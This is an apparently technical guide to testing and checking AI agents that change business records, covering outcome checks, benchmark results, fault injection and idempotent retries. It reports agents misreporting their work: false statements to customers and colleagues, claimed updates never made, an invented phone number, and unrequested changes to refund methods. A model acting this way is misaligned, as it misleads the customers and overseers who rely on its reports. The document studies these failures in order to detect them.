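The first three lines can run on every later query of this kind. The last line takes an analyst's time, so it suits a test before release or an occasional sample. Thoughtworks blames the error on the missing rule about the two groups, not on the model. That is plausible here, but the article does not test whether another model would have noticed the conflict or asked about it.

### When a request has several meanings

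An agent can often resolve an unclear request by looking at the records. For example, "the lamp" is easy to identify if the order contains only one. In Agent-Diff, 147 of the 224 tasks require the agent to find identifiers that the request does not give. Reviewers made some requests vaguer by removing names or adding similar records, after confirming that the necessary information was available.

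Now suppose the customer writes, "The lamp arrived broken, please sort it out." The order record cannot show whether they want a refund or a replacement. If the possible readings lead to different changes, and neither the records nor company policy settles which one applies, an agent should ask. Until the customer replies, part 1 of the check should require a question that offers both options, and part 3 should allow no other change.

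The agent also fails if it asks for clarification of a clear request. A customer who has asked for a refund of the lamp should not have to explain it again, so the test set needs clear requests as well as ambiguous ones. Anthropic's tests for web search likewise had to include both questions the model should look up and questions it should answer from memory, because testing only one kind would have pushed the model too far in that direction.

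Once the customer has replied, the check can list the acceptable outcomes:

```text
PASS if exactly one of these holds, and the customer chose it
    A: one refund of 60.00 euros to the original card, no new shipment
    B: one replacement lamp shipped, no refund
```

If sending either of two items would be acceptable, a check that requires "exactly one" fails an agent that sends both. If there are too many valid outcomes to list, the check can test for the properties they share. For a technician's visit, it might accept any free slot on Tuesday with a technician qualified for the repair.

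### Outcomes or procedure

People disagree about whether a check should include part 4. The argument for including it is that a run can be a corrupt success, ending with the right records even though the agent broke a required procedure. Cao, Driouich and Thomas measured this in *Beyond Task Completion* using the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times each on every task and used GPT-5 to judge the transcripts.

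A success counted only if the agent also followed company policy, described that policy correctly, reported tool results accurately, claimed only actions it had taken, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered their questions.

| Model | Retail: passed the benchmark | Retail: also met all six requirements | Airline: passed the benchmark | Airline: also met all six requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
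| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were therefore corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. The requirements also changed the ranking on the retail benchmark, where Mistral beat Kimi without them but fell behind with them.

One airline customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up the profile, which showed regular membership, but handed the case to a human colleague with a note describing the customer as a Gold member. The run earned full marks because the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. In another run, Kimi booked the right flights but told the customer that an 11 p.m. departure was at 5 p.m. When the customer's chosen refund method failed, Kimi switched to another without asking.

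These examples are serious, but the 27–78% range includes successes in which the agent only misstated a rule or a price, as well as those in which it skipped a required step. Among GPT-5's errors on airline tasks, 35% were breaches of policy and 30% were false statements about policy. Either kind of error, however small, disqualifies a run, and Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future.

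The results also depend on a judge that was one of the models under test. Cao and colleagues checked 150 of its assessments by hand and confirmed 134. They also read all 131 airline successes it had flagged and confirmed 124 as corrupt. These checks are good evidence that most of the flags were deserved, but much weaker evidence about violations the judge missed, so the true share could be higher.

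Reading the transcripts also exposed faults in the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow them to cancel or change. GPT-5 refused and offered a new booking for $186, which the rules permit. The customer accepted, but the simulated customer's message also ended the conversation, so the agent never made the booking. It passed only because of this. If it had booked the flight, it would have failed the database comparison, because the task's designers had not expected a new booking. The task's written criteria would have allowed one, since they only forbade cancelling or changing the old ticket.

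The same example supports the other side of the dispute, that a strict check fails good work the check's designer did not foresee. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers missed, and recommends grading the result instead. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice about complex coding tasks, though it accepts strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution. Anthropic also mentions a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed after finding a policy loophole that gave the customer a better result. An airline might object to the use of that loophole, in which case the person responsible for the policy has to decide whether the check or the agent was wrong.

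The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic's own sample check for a refund requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to $100 or less and send a confirmation, but not in any particular order. Skipping the identity check is a fault even when the customer turns out to be genuine, because the next one may not be. But requiring the agent to look up the price before the delivery date would protect nobody. Part 4 should therefore contain only steps that someone would insist on even if the outcome were right, and accept any permitted way of carrying them out.

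Recording the agent's steps can also reveal changes that an outcome check misses. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) argues that a revised instruction or a changed tool can alter how an agent plans without affecting the measured outcome. A change in the usual steps can therefore be a reason to investigate, even if the run still passes.

### Testing the check itself

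A check is a program and can contain errors. It may pass a wrong run or fail a correct one. To measure both, a team needs runs whose correctness it already knows:

1. Complete the task correctly in several different ways. The check should pass every run.
2. Copy a correct run and plant one error, such as a refund of 59 euros or a changed address. The check should fail every copy.
3. Run an agent that does nothing. The check should fail it.

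The different routes in step 1 are necessary because a check may accept only the one solution its author had in mind. *VerifierBench* also repeats the check on the same final state to confirm that the verdict does not change. The team then calculates two rates:

$$f = \frac{\text{wrong runs that passed}}{\text{all wrong runs}}, \qquad g = \frac{\text{correct runs that failed}}{\text{all correct runs}}$$

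Wrong passes are especially harmful if the software lets an agent try again until the check passes. If each attempt is correct with probability *p*, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,f}{(1-p)\,f + p\,(1-g)}$$

With *p* = 0.6, *f* = 0.1 and *g* = 0, the share of accepted results that are wrong is 0.04 / 0.64, or about 6%. Further attempts produce more accepted results but don't change this share.

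*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passed 38% of airline tasks and 6% of retail tasks on τ-bench. In some tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund for a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, so an agent that never answers the customer gets the same result as one that refuses properly. Adding to part 1 a message that gives the reason for the refusal would distinguish the two agents.

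A check can reject an agent that does nothing and still accept a wrong result. *Veritas* (2026) examined 146 tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 24 of them, an agent that did nothing passed the database comparison. In another 33, the check rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted a run that was only nearly right.

Not every planted error makes the outcome wrong. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports 17,857 runs with a planted error. The written checks detected 5,534 of the errors, and a comparison with the known correct result revealed another 6,394. This is a strong reason to include such a comparison whenever a correct result is available. Neither method detected the remaining 5,929, some of which may have been harmless. A person or an independent comparison has to determine which planted changes made the outcome wrong before anyone counts how often the checks wrongly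 passed.

When a check rejects correct work, it is easy to blame the agent. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild old software, reports 28 faults in its checks. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers first blamed the model. Some checks required more precision than anyone could reach by following the instructions, so the researchers began solving each case as instructed and recording the accuracy they achieved.

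Anthropic reports a similar problem with CORE-Bench, a set of tasks in which agents reproduce scientific results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because "96.12" was marked wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". Its score rose to 95% after the team fixed such faults and gave the agent a less restrictive setup, so grading explains only part of the increase. Anthropic advises reading transcripts of failed runs, and suspecting the task or the check first when a strong model fails every one of many attempts.

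### Goals that resist a check

The shop ultimately wants the customer's problem solved, but no record shows that directly. A support ticket marked "resolved" is weak evidence if the agent can set the status. Even the right refund doesn't solve the problem if the customer needed a working lamp by the weekend. The customer may write in again or stop buying from the shop, but that evidence arrives too late to check the run.

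Answers that call for judgement are also hard to check. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree about whether a research summary is comprehensive, and that the correct answer can change when the sources change. Cao and colleagues say their method cannot cover unwritten professional norms or detect faulty reasoning that happens to produce the right output.

In these cases, a team can still check the conditions that a good outcome depends on, such as the right refund, an accurate message and no unwanted changes. The name of the check should match what it covers. If a dashboard labels the check "customer problem solved" rather than "refund correct", managers will take a high pass rate to mean that customers are satisfied.

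## Testing whole workflows before release

Before release, a team can run the agent through a whole workflow in a copy of its systems and then apply the check to the records. Engineers call this a stateful test because each step works on the records that earlier steps left.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* describes a recent example, Thinkingbox, built by researchers at Microsoft and four universities. Thinkingbox's 507 tasks cover online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, IT support inside a bank, and IT and HR support inside a consulting firm. The tasks require about four to nine actions on average, depending on the field.

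### One run, step by step

In one task, a bank employee asks for more access to an internal admin panel. He can only read it, and his promotion entitles him to make changes. A run goes like this:

1. **Reset the records.** The software loads the same starting data every time, including the employee's read-only access. It also fixes the date, because many policies depend on it.
2. **Isolate the tools.** The agent's tools work on a private copy of the data. If two runs shared a copy, an upgrade from one run would still be there in the next, and an agent that did nothing could pass.
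3. **Simulate the user.** The opening message is always the same. After that, a second language model plays the employee. It has a short list of facts, such as his email address and his promotion, with instructions to reveal them only when the agent asks and to invent nothing. It cannot see the records or the checks.
4. **Let the agent act.** The agent reads the policy, looks up the employee and requests the new access level. The tool returns an error because he already has access to the panel. The agent should remove the old level first, but instead it tells him that it has updated his access.
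5. **Extract the changes.** The software compares the records with the correct final version. It finds 12 access entries instead of 13 and five support tickets instead of six.
6. **Apply the hidden checks.** Each check *c<sub>i</sub>* gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the software multiplies the results:

$$V = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_m$$

A single failed check makes *V* zero, so this run fails.

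7. **Repeat.** Every model attempts every task 20 times, which makes 10,140 runs per model. The simulated user's wording varies between runs, so the repetitions also test how the agent copes with different conversations.

### What the scores show

The share of single attempts that succeed is called pass@1. The table gives it for four of the 18 models that the researchers tested.

| Model | All tasks | Retail | Insurance | Booking | Bank IT | Consulting |
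|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 80.71% | 65.80% | 49.95% | 70.62% | 66.19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 76.33% | 62.65% | 68.12% | 65.34% | 54.60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.73% | 46.55% | 55.87% | 60.87% | 56.83% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 82.24% | 50.80% | 61.83% | 41.35% | 51.63% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are too close overall to rank, but GPT-5.4 is 18 points ahead on bookings. Kimi-K3 has the best retail score of any model, but its score on the bank's IT tasks is only half as high. A team choosing a model should therefore look at the scores for its own kind of work.

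Most failed runs look finished. The researchers examined 79,853 failures by 12 models. In 85% of them, the agent had closed the conversation normally, without leaving a question open. In 81%, it had also called a tool that changes records. In 67%, both were true and the last tool response contained no explicit error. A monitor that relied on these three signs would count two thirds of the failures as successes. Comparing the records showed unwanted extra changes in 43% of the failures and missing changes in 25%.

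The researchers also sorted failures into four categories. Averaged over 14 models, the shares were:

| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Tool usage: the agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup | 79.9% |
| Wrong state update: the agent changed a record, but the result was wrong | 10.3% |
| Incomplete user resolution: the agent ended with an incomplete or contradictory reply | 7.0% |
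| No state-changing action: the agent looked things up but never made the required change | 2.9% |

A program assigns these labels by checking them in a fixed order, starting with tool usage, and stopping at the first that fits. A run counts as tool usage if the agent fails to recover from an unsuccessful lookup and later updates the wrong record, or if it misunderstands a policy and requests something that the tool then refuses. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show that tools caused those failures, and the paper describes the labels as observable diagnostics, not unique causes.

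Salesforce reports that the strongest model on its CRMAgentBench scored 96% on the easy tasks and 66% on the hard ones. According to Banerjee, the team added the harder tasks because leading models were scoring close to perfect on earlier versions. In one hard task, the agent must find a marketing campaign's identifier before looking up the campaign's return on investment. Others require the agent to ask a clarifying question or refuse an unsafe request. These are the company's own figures, reported without the model's name or the number of tasks, so they are hard to compare with Thinkingbox. They do suggest that a team whose agent passes nearly everything should try harder cases before trusting the score.

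### One success or twenty in a row

A shop cares whether its agent handles the same kind of refund correctly every time. Two measures describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability *θ*, independently of the others, then:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-\theta)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \theta^k$$

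In Banerjee's example, an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten has only about a one-in-three chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

Nobody knows *θ*, so a team has to estimate both measures from test runs. Suppose that the agent made *N* attempts at a task and *c* succeeded. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ ways to pick *k* of those attempts. In $\binom{N-c}{k}$ of them every attempt failed, and in $\binom{c}{k}$ every attempt succeeded. This gives the estimates:

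$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

If an agent succeeds in 10 of 20 attempts at a task, 120 of the 1,140 possible sets of three attempts (*k* = 3) contain only successes, and another 120 contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts is therefore 89.5%, and the estimated chance of three successes is 10.5%. The benchmark's score on each measure is the average of that estimate over all tasks.

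This estimate of pass^k is zero whenever a task has fewer than *k* successes, so it cannot distinguish between models that rarely succeed on hard tasks. Thinkingbox therefore uses the simpler estimate (*c*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which gives 12.5% in the example but is too high on average.

The average over tasks hides something important. If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed in all 20 attempts about 0.03% of the time:

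$$0.665^{20} \approx 0.0003$$

Its published pass^20 is 47.53%. The two figures are compatible only if the chance of success differs greatly from task to task, and the counts confirm that it does:

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks passed in no run | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 79.09% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 71.01% |
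| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 91.12% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 93.89% |

Opus 5 either always passed or always failed 347 of the 507 tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so for only 99. Kimi-K3's published pass^20 of 17.60% isn't quite comparable with Opus 5's 47.53%. Opus 5's score is exactly the share of tasks it passed 20 times, but Kimi-K3's includes partial credit for tasks it passed most of the time. Kimi-K3 scores 13.4% if only tasks with 20 successes are counted.

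GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 scored less than one point apart on a single attempt, but when a task counted only if the model passed it on every attempt, Astra passed more than three times as many.

### Which tasks to delegate

A team using a model like Opus 5 can identify the kinds of task the model always completes, delegate those, and keep the rest for people until it finds out why the model fails them. The 106 tasks that Opus 5 never completed are not all impossible or badly written. Kimi-K3 failed every attempt on only 31 tasks, so it completed at least 75 of the 106 at least once. When a model fails the same task 20 times, it may be misreading the same rule each time, in which case a clearer instruction might fix the problem.

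This plan works only if the team can recognise a safe task when the request arrives. "Booking" is too broad, because Opus 5 completes half of the booking runs. "Change the date of an individual booking with no fee" might be narrow enough. If nothing in the request distinguishes the tasks that always succeed from those that always fail, customers still get a correct result only about two thirds of the time.

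Kimi-K3 can complete almost every task, but it is harder to use because nobody can predict which attempt will succeed. Repeated attempts would help if a reliable check could pick out the correct result and the failed attempts did no harm. Thinkingbox resets the records each time, but in a live shop a failed attempt may already have refunded the wrong item. An agent like this is better suited to preparing changes that a check or a person approves before they take effect.

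Passing all 20 runs is also weaker evidence of reliability than it may seem. A task with a 95% chance of success passes all 20 about 36% of the time, so some of the 241 tasks probably passed by luck. At 95% confidence, 20 successes in 20 runs show only that the chance of success is at least about 86%. For a workflow that moves a lot of money, a team will want many more runs.

### Testing whether a fact changes the action

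An agent can read a fact correctly, write it down and then do something that fact should have ruled out. In one of Thinkingbox's insurance tasks, a customer asks for more time to pay. Company policy allows customers in her category two such arrangements in 12 months. The agent looks up her history and correctly records "2 prior arrangements in 12 months" in a support ticket, then grants a third.

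Suppose she had made only one arrangement before. If the agent had recorded that number and granted the extension, the run would have passed. But the record wouldn't show that the agent had checked the number against the limit before granting the extension, because an agent that grants every extension would produce the same record.

To find out, a team can build a pair of test cases that are identical except for one fact that should change the action. For the extension request, the agent should grant the extension if the customer has had one prior arrangement and refuse it if the customer has had two. The agent gets credit only if it acts correctly in both cases. For the lamp refund, the cases could differ only in whether the order has a fraud hold, or only in whether someone has already issued the refund.

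*StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to test Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one set of 300 pairs, the user supplied a value the tool needed in one version and left it out of the other. When the value was supplied, the model chose the right tool in 97–98% of responses. When it was left out, the model's reasoning mentioned the missing value in 95% of responses, but the model asked the user for it in only 65%.

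In one response, the model concluded that it should ask for the user's phone number to set up two-factor authentication, but then called the tool with "+1234567890", which the user had never given. Among the responses that recognised such a gap and decided to ask or take some other step first, 17.4% called the tool anyway.

An agent's reasoning and its tool call are both text that the model generates, and the call may not follow from the reasoning. Reading the reasoning can help an engineer find a fault, but to learn whether a fact mentioned there affected the call, the engineer has to change that fact and see what the agent does.

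Lu and colleagues also used the pairs for training. A fixed copy of the original model reads what the agent wrote and calculates how likely each word fragment *y<sub>t</sub>* is in each of the two situations, given the fragments before it:

$$r_t = \log \pi_0(y_t \mid \text{current situation}) - \log \pi_0(y_t \mid \text{paired situation})$$

The copy also receives an example of how to act correctly in each situation. If the phone number is missing, "I need to ask" fits the current situation better and gets a positive score, while a sentence that assumes the number is known gets a negative score. Training makes fragments with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, and also rewards completing the task. The researchers limit each score to between −1 and 1.

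After this training, the share of responses in which the agent decided to wait but called the tool anyway fell from 17.4% to 4.5%. Its score for acting correctly in both halves of a pair rose from 63.5% to 76.9%, partly because it had practised on varied situations. On a separate set of pairs that required looking up a missing value, the agent scored 80.2% after training with only the task reward and 85.8% after training with the full method.

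All the models in this study have between 4 and 14 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the largest models. Another language model labeled the content of the reasoning, although its labels agreed well with a second model's.

In their paired tests, Lu and colleagues discarded cases in which the agent could still infer the missing value from the rest of the message. They also ran a control that removed irrelevant parts of the history, which should have changed nothing. The type of action stayed the same in 93–96% of comparisons, so a different action in a single pair may be chance. Running both halves of each pair several times separates a real effect from random variation.

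### Changing records and faking receipts

Thinkingbox leaves out two conditions that agents meet in live systems. Only the agent can change the records during a run, and the tools pass their errors on to the agent. A team therefore has to create these conditions on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. The lamp refund could have three such tests:

| Fault | What the test software does | What a correct run looks like |
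|---|---|---|
| A record changes mid-run | After the agent has looked up the order, the software adds a refund for the lamp, as if a colleague had issued it. | There is exactly one refund, and the agent tells the customer that it already exists. |
| False success | The refund tool returns a success receipt but writes nothing. | The agent notices that there is no refund and retries, or hands the case to a person. It does not tell the customer that the refund is on its way. |
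| False failure | The refund tool issues the refund but returns an error. | There is exactly one refund, because the agent checks before trying again. |

The test should change the record after an event, such as the order lookup, rather than after a set number of seconds. With a fixed delay, a fast agent might finish before the change, and a slow one might not look up the order until after it. Neither run would test whether the agent notices that a fact has gone out of date.

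The agent also needs a way to discover the fault. If none of its tools lists existing refunds, it cannot tell a false receipt from a true one. The test then confirms only that a tool is missing, which a better model won't fix. If the false success persists on every retry, the only right outcome is to hand the case over, so the written check has to accept a handover.

The team should also run each test without the fault. An agent that fails both versions has some other problem. If an agent handles a false receipt correctly but asks a person for help with every ordinary refund, it is too cautious to be useful. The team should report results from the tests with faults separately from the ordinary pass rate, because it chose how often the faults occur.

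In Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment with altered receipts, models did worse both when a receipt falsely reported success and when it falsely reported failure. This suggests that testing only for false successes would miss part of the problem.

### Checking a workflow without running it

Some faults are visible in a workflow's design before any model runs. Frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI let developers define an agent's work as a graph of steps and the permitted moves between them. A step can be a model call, a tool call, a branching point or an approval by a person. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph from the workflow's code and checks it for faults.

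In one example, an agent sorts incoming emails into urgent and normal ones, drafts replies and sends them. A developer adds a drafting step for normal emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. Urgent emails still work, so a test with only urgent emails passes. A search of the workflow graph finds that the new drafting step has no outgoing connection and prints the path to it.

The same kind of search can test whether an agent could skip a required approval. The program removes every approval step from the graph and searches again from the start. If it can still reach the refund tool, at least one path leads to a refund without approval.

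The program can also check the order of steps, for example that a human review follows every email draft. It does this by exploring every combination of position in the graph and progress on the rule. In one workflow, this exposed a missing review that did not appear in ten random simulated runs. The basic checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps.

Of 18 test workflows, five had structural faults such as dead ends, and ten had no human approval step. Some of the ten may not need one, because their tasks carry little risk. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and included faults on purpose, so the results are evidence of what the program can detect, not of how common the faults are.

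A graph shows which steps can follow one another, but not what happens inside them. An agent that refunds the mug takes the same path as one that refunds the lamp. The check also has more specific limits:

- It treats every branch as possible, so it may report a path that no real request would take.
- If the software changes the graph while the agent is running, the earlier result may no longer apply.
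- In LangGraph, it recognises an approval step by the word "human" in the name, so it would take a step called "manager review" for a model call.

A workflow can also satisfy a rule that is wrong. One of the sample rules requires approval after a software deployment, so a workflow that deploys before getting approval would pass, although most companies want approval first.

Graph checks are most useful when the developer has fixed the order of the important steps. In the lamp example's simple loop, the model can call almost any tool at any time, so the graph rules out very little. To guarantee that a person approves large refunds, the shop should build the approval into the workflow as a separate step that the model cannot skip.

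### Why test results may not hold in live use

The most basic problem is that a company's requests differ from the test tasks. Thinkingbox bases its tasks on confidential business cases but replaces all the people and records with invented ones, and it doesn't claim that the tasks represent business work in general. Even a different mix of fields can change how models compare. Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost level on the full benchmark, but if four fifths of a company's requests were bookings and one fifth retail, the published scores would imply success rates of about 56% for Opus 5 and 70% for GPT-5.4.

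Scores on other kinds of work are an even weaker guide. Eight of the models were also tested on HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, and all scored between 91% and 95%, but their scores on Thinkingbox ranged from 19% to 67%.

The simulated customers are easier to deal with than many real ones. They stay cooperative, don't change their minds and are instructed not to invent facts. A real customer may give the wrong order number, ask for something else halfway through or stop replying. The researchers also left out workflows with several defensible outcomes, where an agent has to use more judgement.

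The simulation has errors of its own. Two model judges flagged 6.3% of 19,390 simulated replies for unsupported or contradictory claims. Two people who reviewed 60 of the flagged replies each confirmed only about half, so the true share is uncertain. The flagged share was 1.7% in conversations with Opus 5 and 10.4% with GPT-5.4, so some agents may have faced misleading replies more often than others.

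For 477 of the 507 tasks, the verdict depends only on the records, so a run can pass even if the agent told the customer something false.

The test systems are also small, with between 72 and 231 rows in each field's database. An agent that searches for "Maria Rodriguez" might find several among a million customers, but is unlikely to in a database this small. If the test copy also lacks the company's own automatic workflows, it cannot reveal the hidden side effects that World of Workflows measured.

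A model can also adapt to a particular test environment. Qwen3.8-27B scored 51.70% before training on separate practice tasks in Thinkingbox and 60.78% afterward. The model may have become better at business work in general or learned the conventions of this environment. Only a test in a different environment could distinguish the two.

The results also apply only to the configuration tested. The researchers set most models to medium reasoning and limited each response to 4,096 tokens. A company that uses other settings, instructions or tools is running a different agent, which needs its own test. The company should repeat that test whenever it changes the model, a tool or a policy.

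A company can make its tests more like production by building tasks from its own past cases and copying its business rules into the test system. It cannot copy everything that happens outside its own systems, such as a customer's bank returning a refund weeks later.

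## Checking what an action changed while the workflow runs

Tests before release cannot catch everything, so a live workflow also needs checks around each write (a tool call that changes a record). In the lamp example, the most important write is the request to refund 60 euros to the customer's card.

### Before the refund goes out

The order may have changed since the agent looked it up. Just before sending the request, the software that runs the agent should therefore reread the facts the request depends on: existing refunds, fraud holds, the lamp's price and the card used to buy it.

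Someone could still change the order between this reading and the write. A conditional write keeps the software from acting on an outdated reading, because the database accepts the write only if the order still has the version number the software last read. Locking the order until the write is complete has the same effect.

An approval can also go out of date. A supervisor might approve a refund at 10:00, and at 10:05 the customer might ask for a replacement instead. The approval would no longer apply, even though the tool call would look exactly the same. Zhang and colleagues built a run-time checking system called EffectMatch, which accepts an approval only if it comes from the designated person or program, refers to the current version of the records and has not already been used for another execution. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before the first write, so if the program crashes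 after that, a restart cannot send a second refund.

### After the refund goes out

After the write, the software should use its own read-only access to read the result from the system of record, without going through the agent. In the lamp example, it retrieves every refund on the order from the payment provider and checks that there is exactly one, for 60 euros, to the original card.

It should also compare the shop's records with a copy from before the write. Zhang and colleagues tried this on four tasks from ToolSandbox, a set of simulated phone tasks such as switching off Wi-Fi. They added a reminder the user hadn't asked for, and all 12 runs still passed the benchmark's goal checks. EffectMatch, which compared all the changes, rejected every run with the extra reminder.

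### When the response is missing or incomplete

A tool's response can differ from what the tool did. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* distinguishes four cases, which for the lamp refund would look like this:

- The provider issues the refund, but the connection times out before the response arrives.
- The refund exists, but the provider's list of refunds does not show it yet.
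- The refund tool marks the order line as refunded but does not send the money.
- The request fails because a colleague changed the order after the agent's lookup.

An agent that mistakes a timeout for a failure will send the request again. Payment providers usually refuse to refund more than the customer paid, which would block a second 60-euro refund on this 80-euro order. On an order of 120 euros or more, the second refund would go through.

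The paper's remedy is to check the system of record before retrying. Adapted to the refund, its procedure is:

```text
key = one identifier for this refund
send the refund request with key

repeat at most N times
    read the response
    if it reports success:             stop with "success"
    if it reports a definite failure:  stop with "failure"
    if the result is unclear:
        wait, a little longer each time
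        check the system of record: is the refund there?
            true:     stop with "success"
            unknown:  go round again
            false:    send the request again with the same key

stop with "failure"
```

A check must not return "true" for a refund record with the wrong amount. If a batch of five refunds stops partway through, the software should find out which refunds exist and send only the missing ones.

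A shop using this procedure should still check the result after the write, because the loop accepts a plain "success" without checking it. The loop also returns "failure" when the result is unknown or when it has sent its last retry without checking the outcome. In those cases it should return "unresolved", which is more accurate and less likely to prompt someone to try again.

The researchers tested the procedure in a simulator with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the high fault level, a call had a 35% chance of timing out after the request was sent, and smaller chances of the other three faults. They ran each method 25 times per task and fault level, for 300 runs in total.

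| Task and fault level | Success: blind retry | Success: check first | Duplicates: blind retry | Duplicates: check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

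Duplicates fell in every row, and the drop was statistically significant in four of the six. In the invoice rows, blind retries at the high fault level succeeded in 96% of runs but duplicated an action in 76%, so a high success rate can hide duplicates. The comparison overstates the new method's advantage because the researchers instructed the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys.

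A separate test suggests that most of the benefit came from checking rather than retrying. Retrying without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs, checking before a retry in about 72%, and checking without ever retrying in about 80%. The paper treats the difference between the last two as minor.

### Why checking first can still produce two refunds

The procedure assumes that a refund missing from the records is not still pending. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested that assumption in 25,930 runs with nine models on simulated billing, email, ticketing and other services. When a service had carried out the request and only the response was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in transit and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. In many of these runs, the agent checked,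 found nothing and sent the request again.

Li proves that better reasoning cannot remove this problem. Suppose that a refund request times out. Either the provider never carries it out, or it does so after a delay *δ*. Suppose also that the records take a time *λ* to show a change. An agent that always completes the refund in the first case has to send the request again, at the latest after some time *T*. If

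$$\delta > T + \lambda$$

then everything the agent has seen by then is the same in both cases. It therefore sends the request again in the second case too, and the customer gets two refunds.

Being able to check an action's result can make an agent less careful. The strongest models duplicated actions in 28–31% of runs with these and similar faults when the service let them look up the result, but in 13% when it did not. Without a lookup, they usually asked a person, who in this simulation always knew what had happened. GPT-6 Sol also asked for help less often once it was told that the surrounding software would verify before any retry. Its duplication rate after late requests rose from 50% to 71% because the software's check could not detect a request still in transit either.

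### Making a repeated request harmless

An idempotency key, which is an identifier the caller attaches to a request, avoids the problem. The service carries out the first request with that key and returns the stored result for any repeat, so the caller can safely retry whether the original request was lost, delayed or completed.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, consider a retry justified in two situations: a valid key protects it, or there is proof that the first attempt has ended without effect and cannot take effect later. An empty search result is not such proof. The table applies their analysis to the refund:

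| After the timeout, the agent... | First request has failed for good | First request is still travelling | Refund exists but is not visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeats the request with the same key | 1 refund | 1 refund | 1 refund |
| repeats it with a new key | 1 refund | 2 refunds | 2 refunds |
| does not repeat it | no refund | 1 refund | 1 refund |

When Li gave every write in the simulation an optional key, agents used one in 98% of runs with a fault. Across four models, duplicates after late requests fell from 61% to 9%. When the network delivered one request twice, they fell from 74% to 7%. The agent sees no error in that case, so only a key on the first request can help.

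The remaining duplicates came from how the agents handled the keys. None of the 432 late-request retries with the original key led to a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those retries led to a duplicate. In two more, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and both led to a duplicate.

An agent can change the key unintentionally. *Verified Tool Calls* calculates it from the agent's name, the type of action, the content of the request and a time interval. The wrapper reuses this key for its own retries. But if the agent makes a fresh call and changes the note from "Lamp refund" to "Refund for broken lamp", the key changes. Even the same words would produce a new key in a later time interval. In either case, the provider would treat the call as a request for another refund.

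The software around the agent should therefore create the key once per approved refund, store it before the first attempt and attach it to every retry. It can also store the exact request and resend it. If the agent changes the amount or the note under the old key, Stripe returns an error because the request doesn't match the original. The error interrupts the workflow, but Stripe doesn't send the money twice.

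Letting the model choose the key is risky even when the instructions are clear. Liu and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the original key and explained that no other key would prevent a duplicate. GPT-5.6 Luna used the right key in all 40 decisions. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key in only 10 decisions, used the invalid one in 11, and left 19 unresolved. When the invalid key was labeled "Alternative key string" instead, Luna chose correctly 39 times. The other two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, were right every time. All three ran with reasoning turned off, on four small software tasks.

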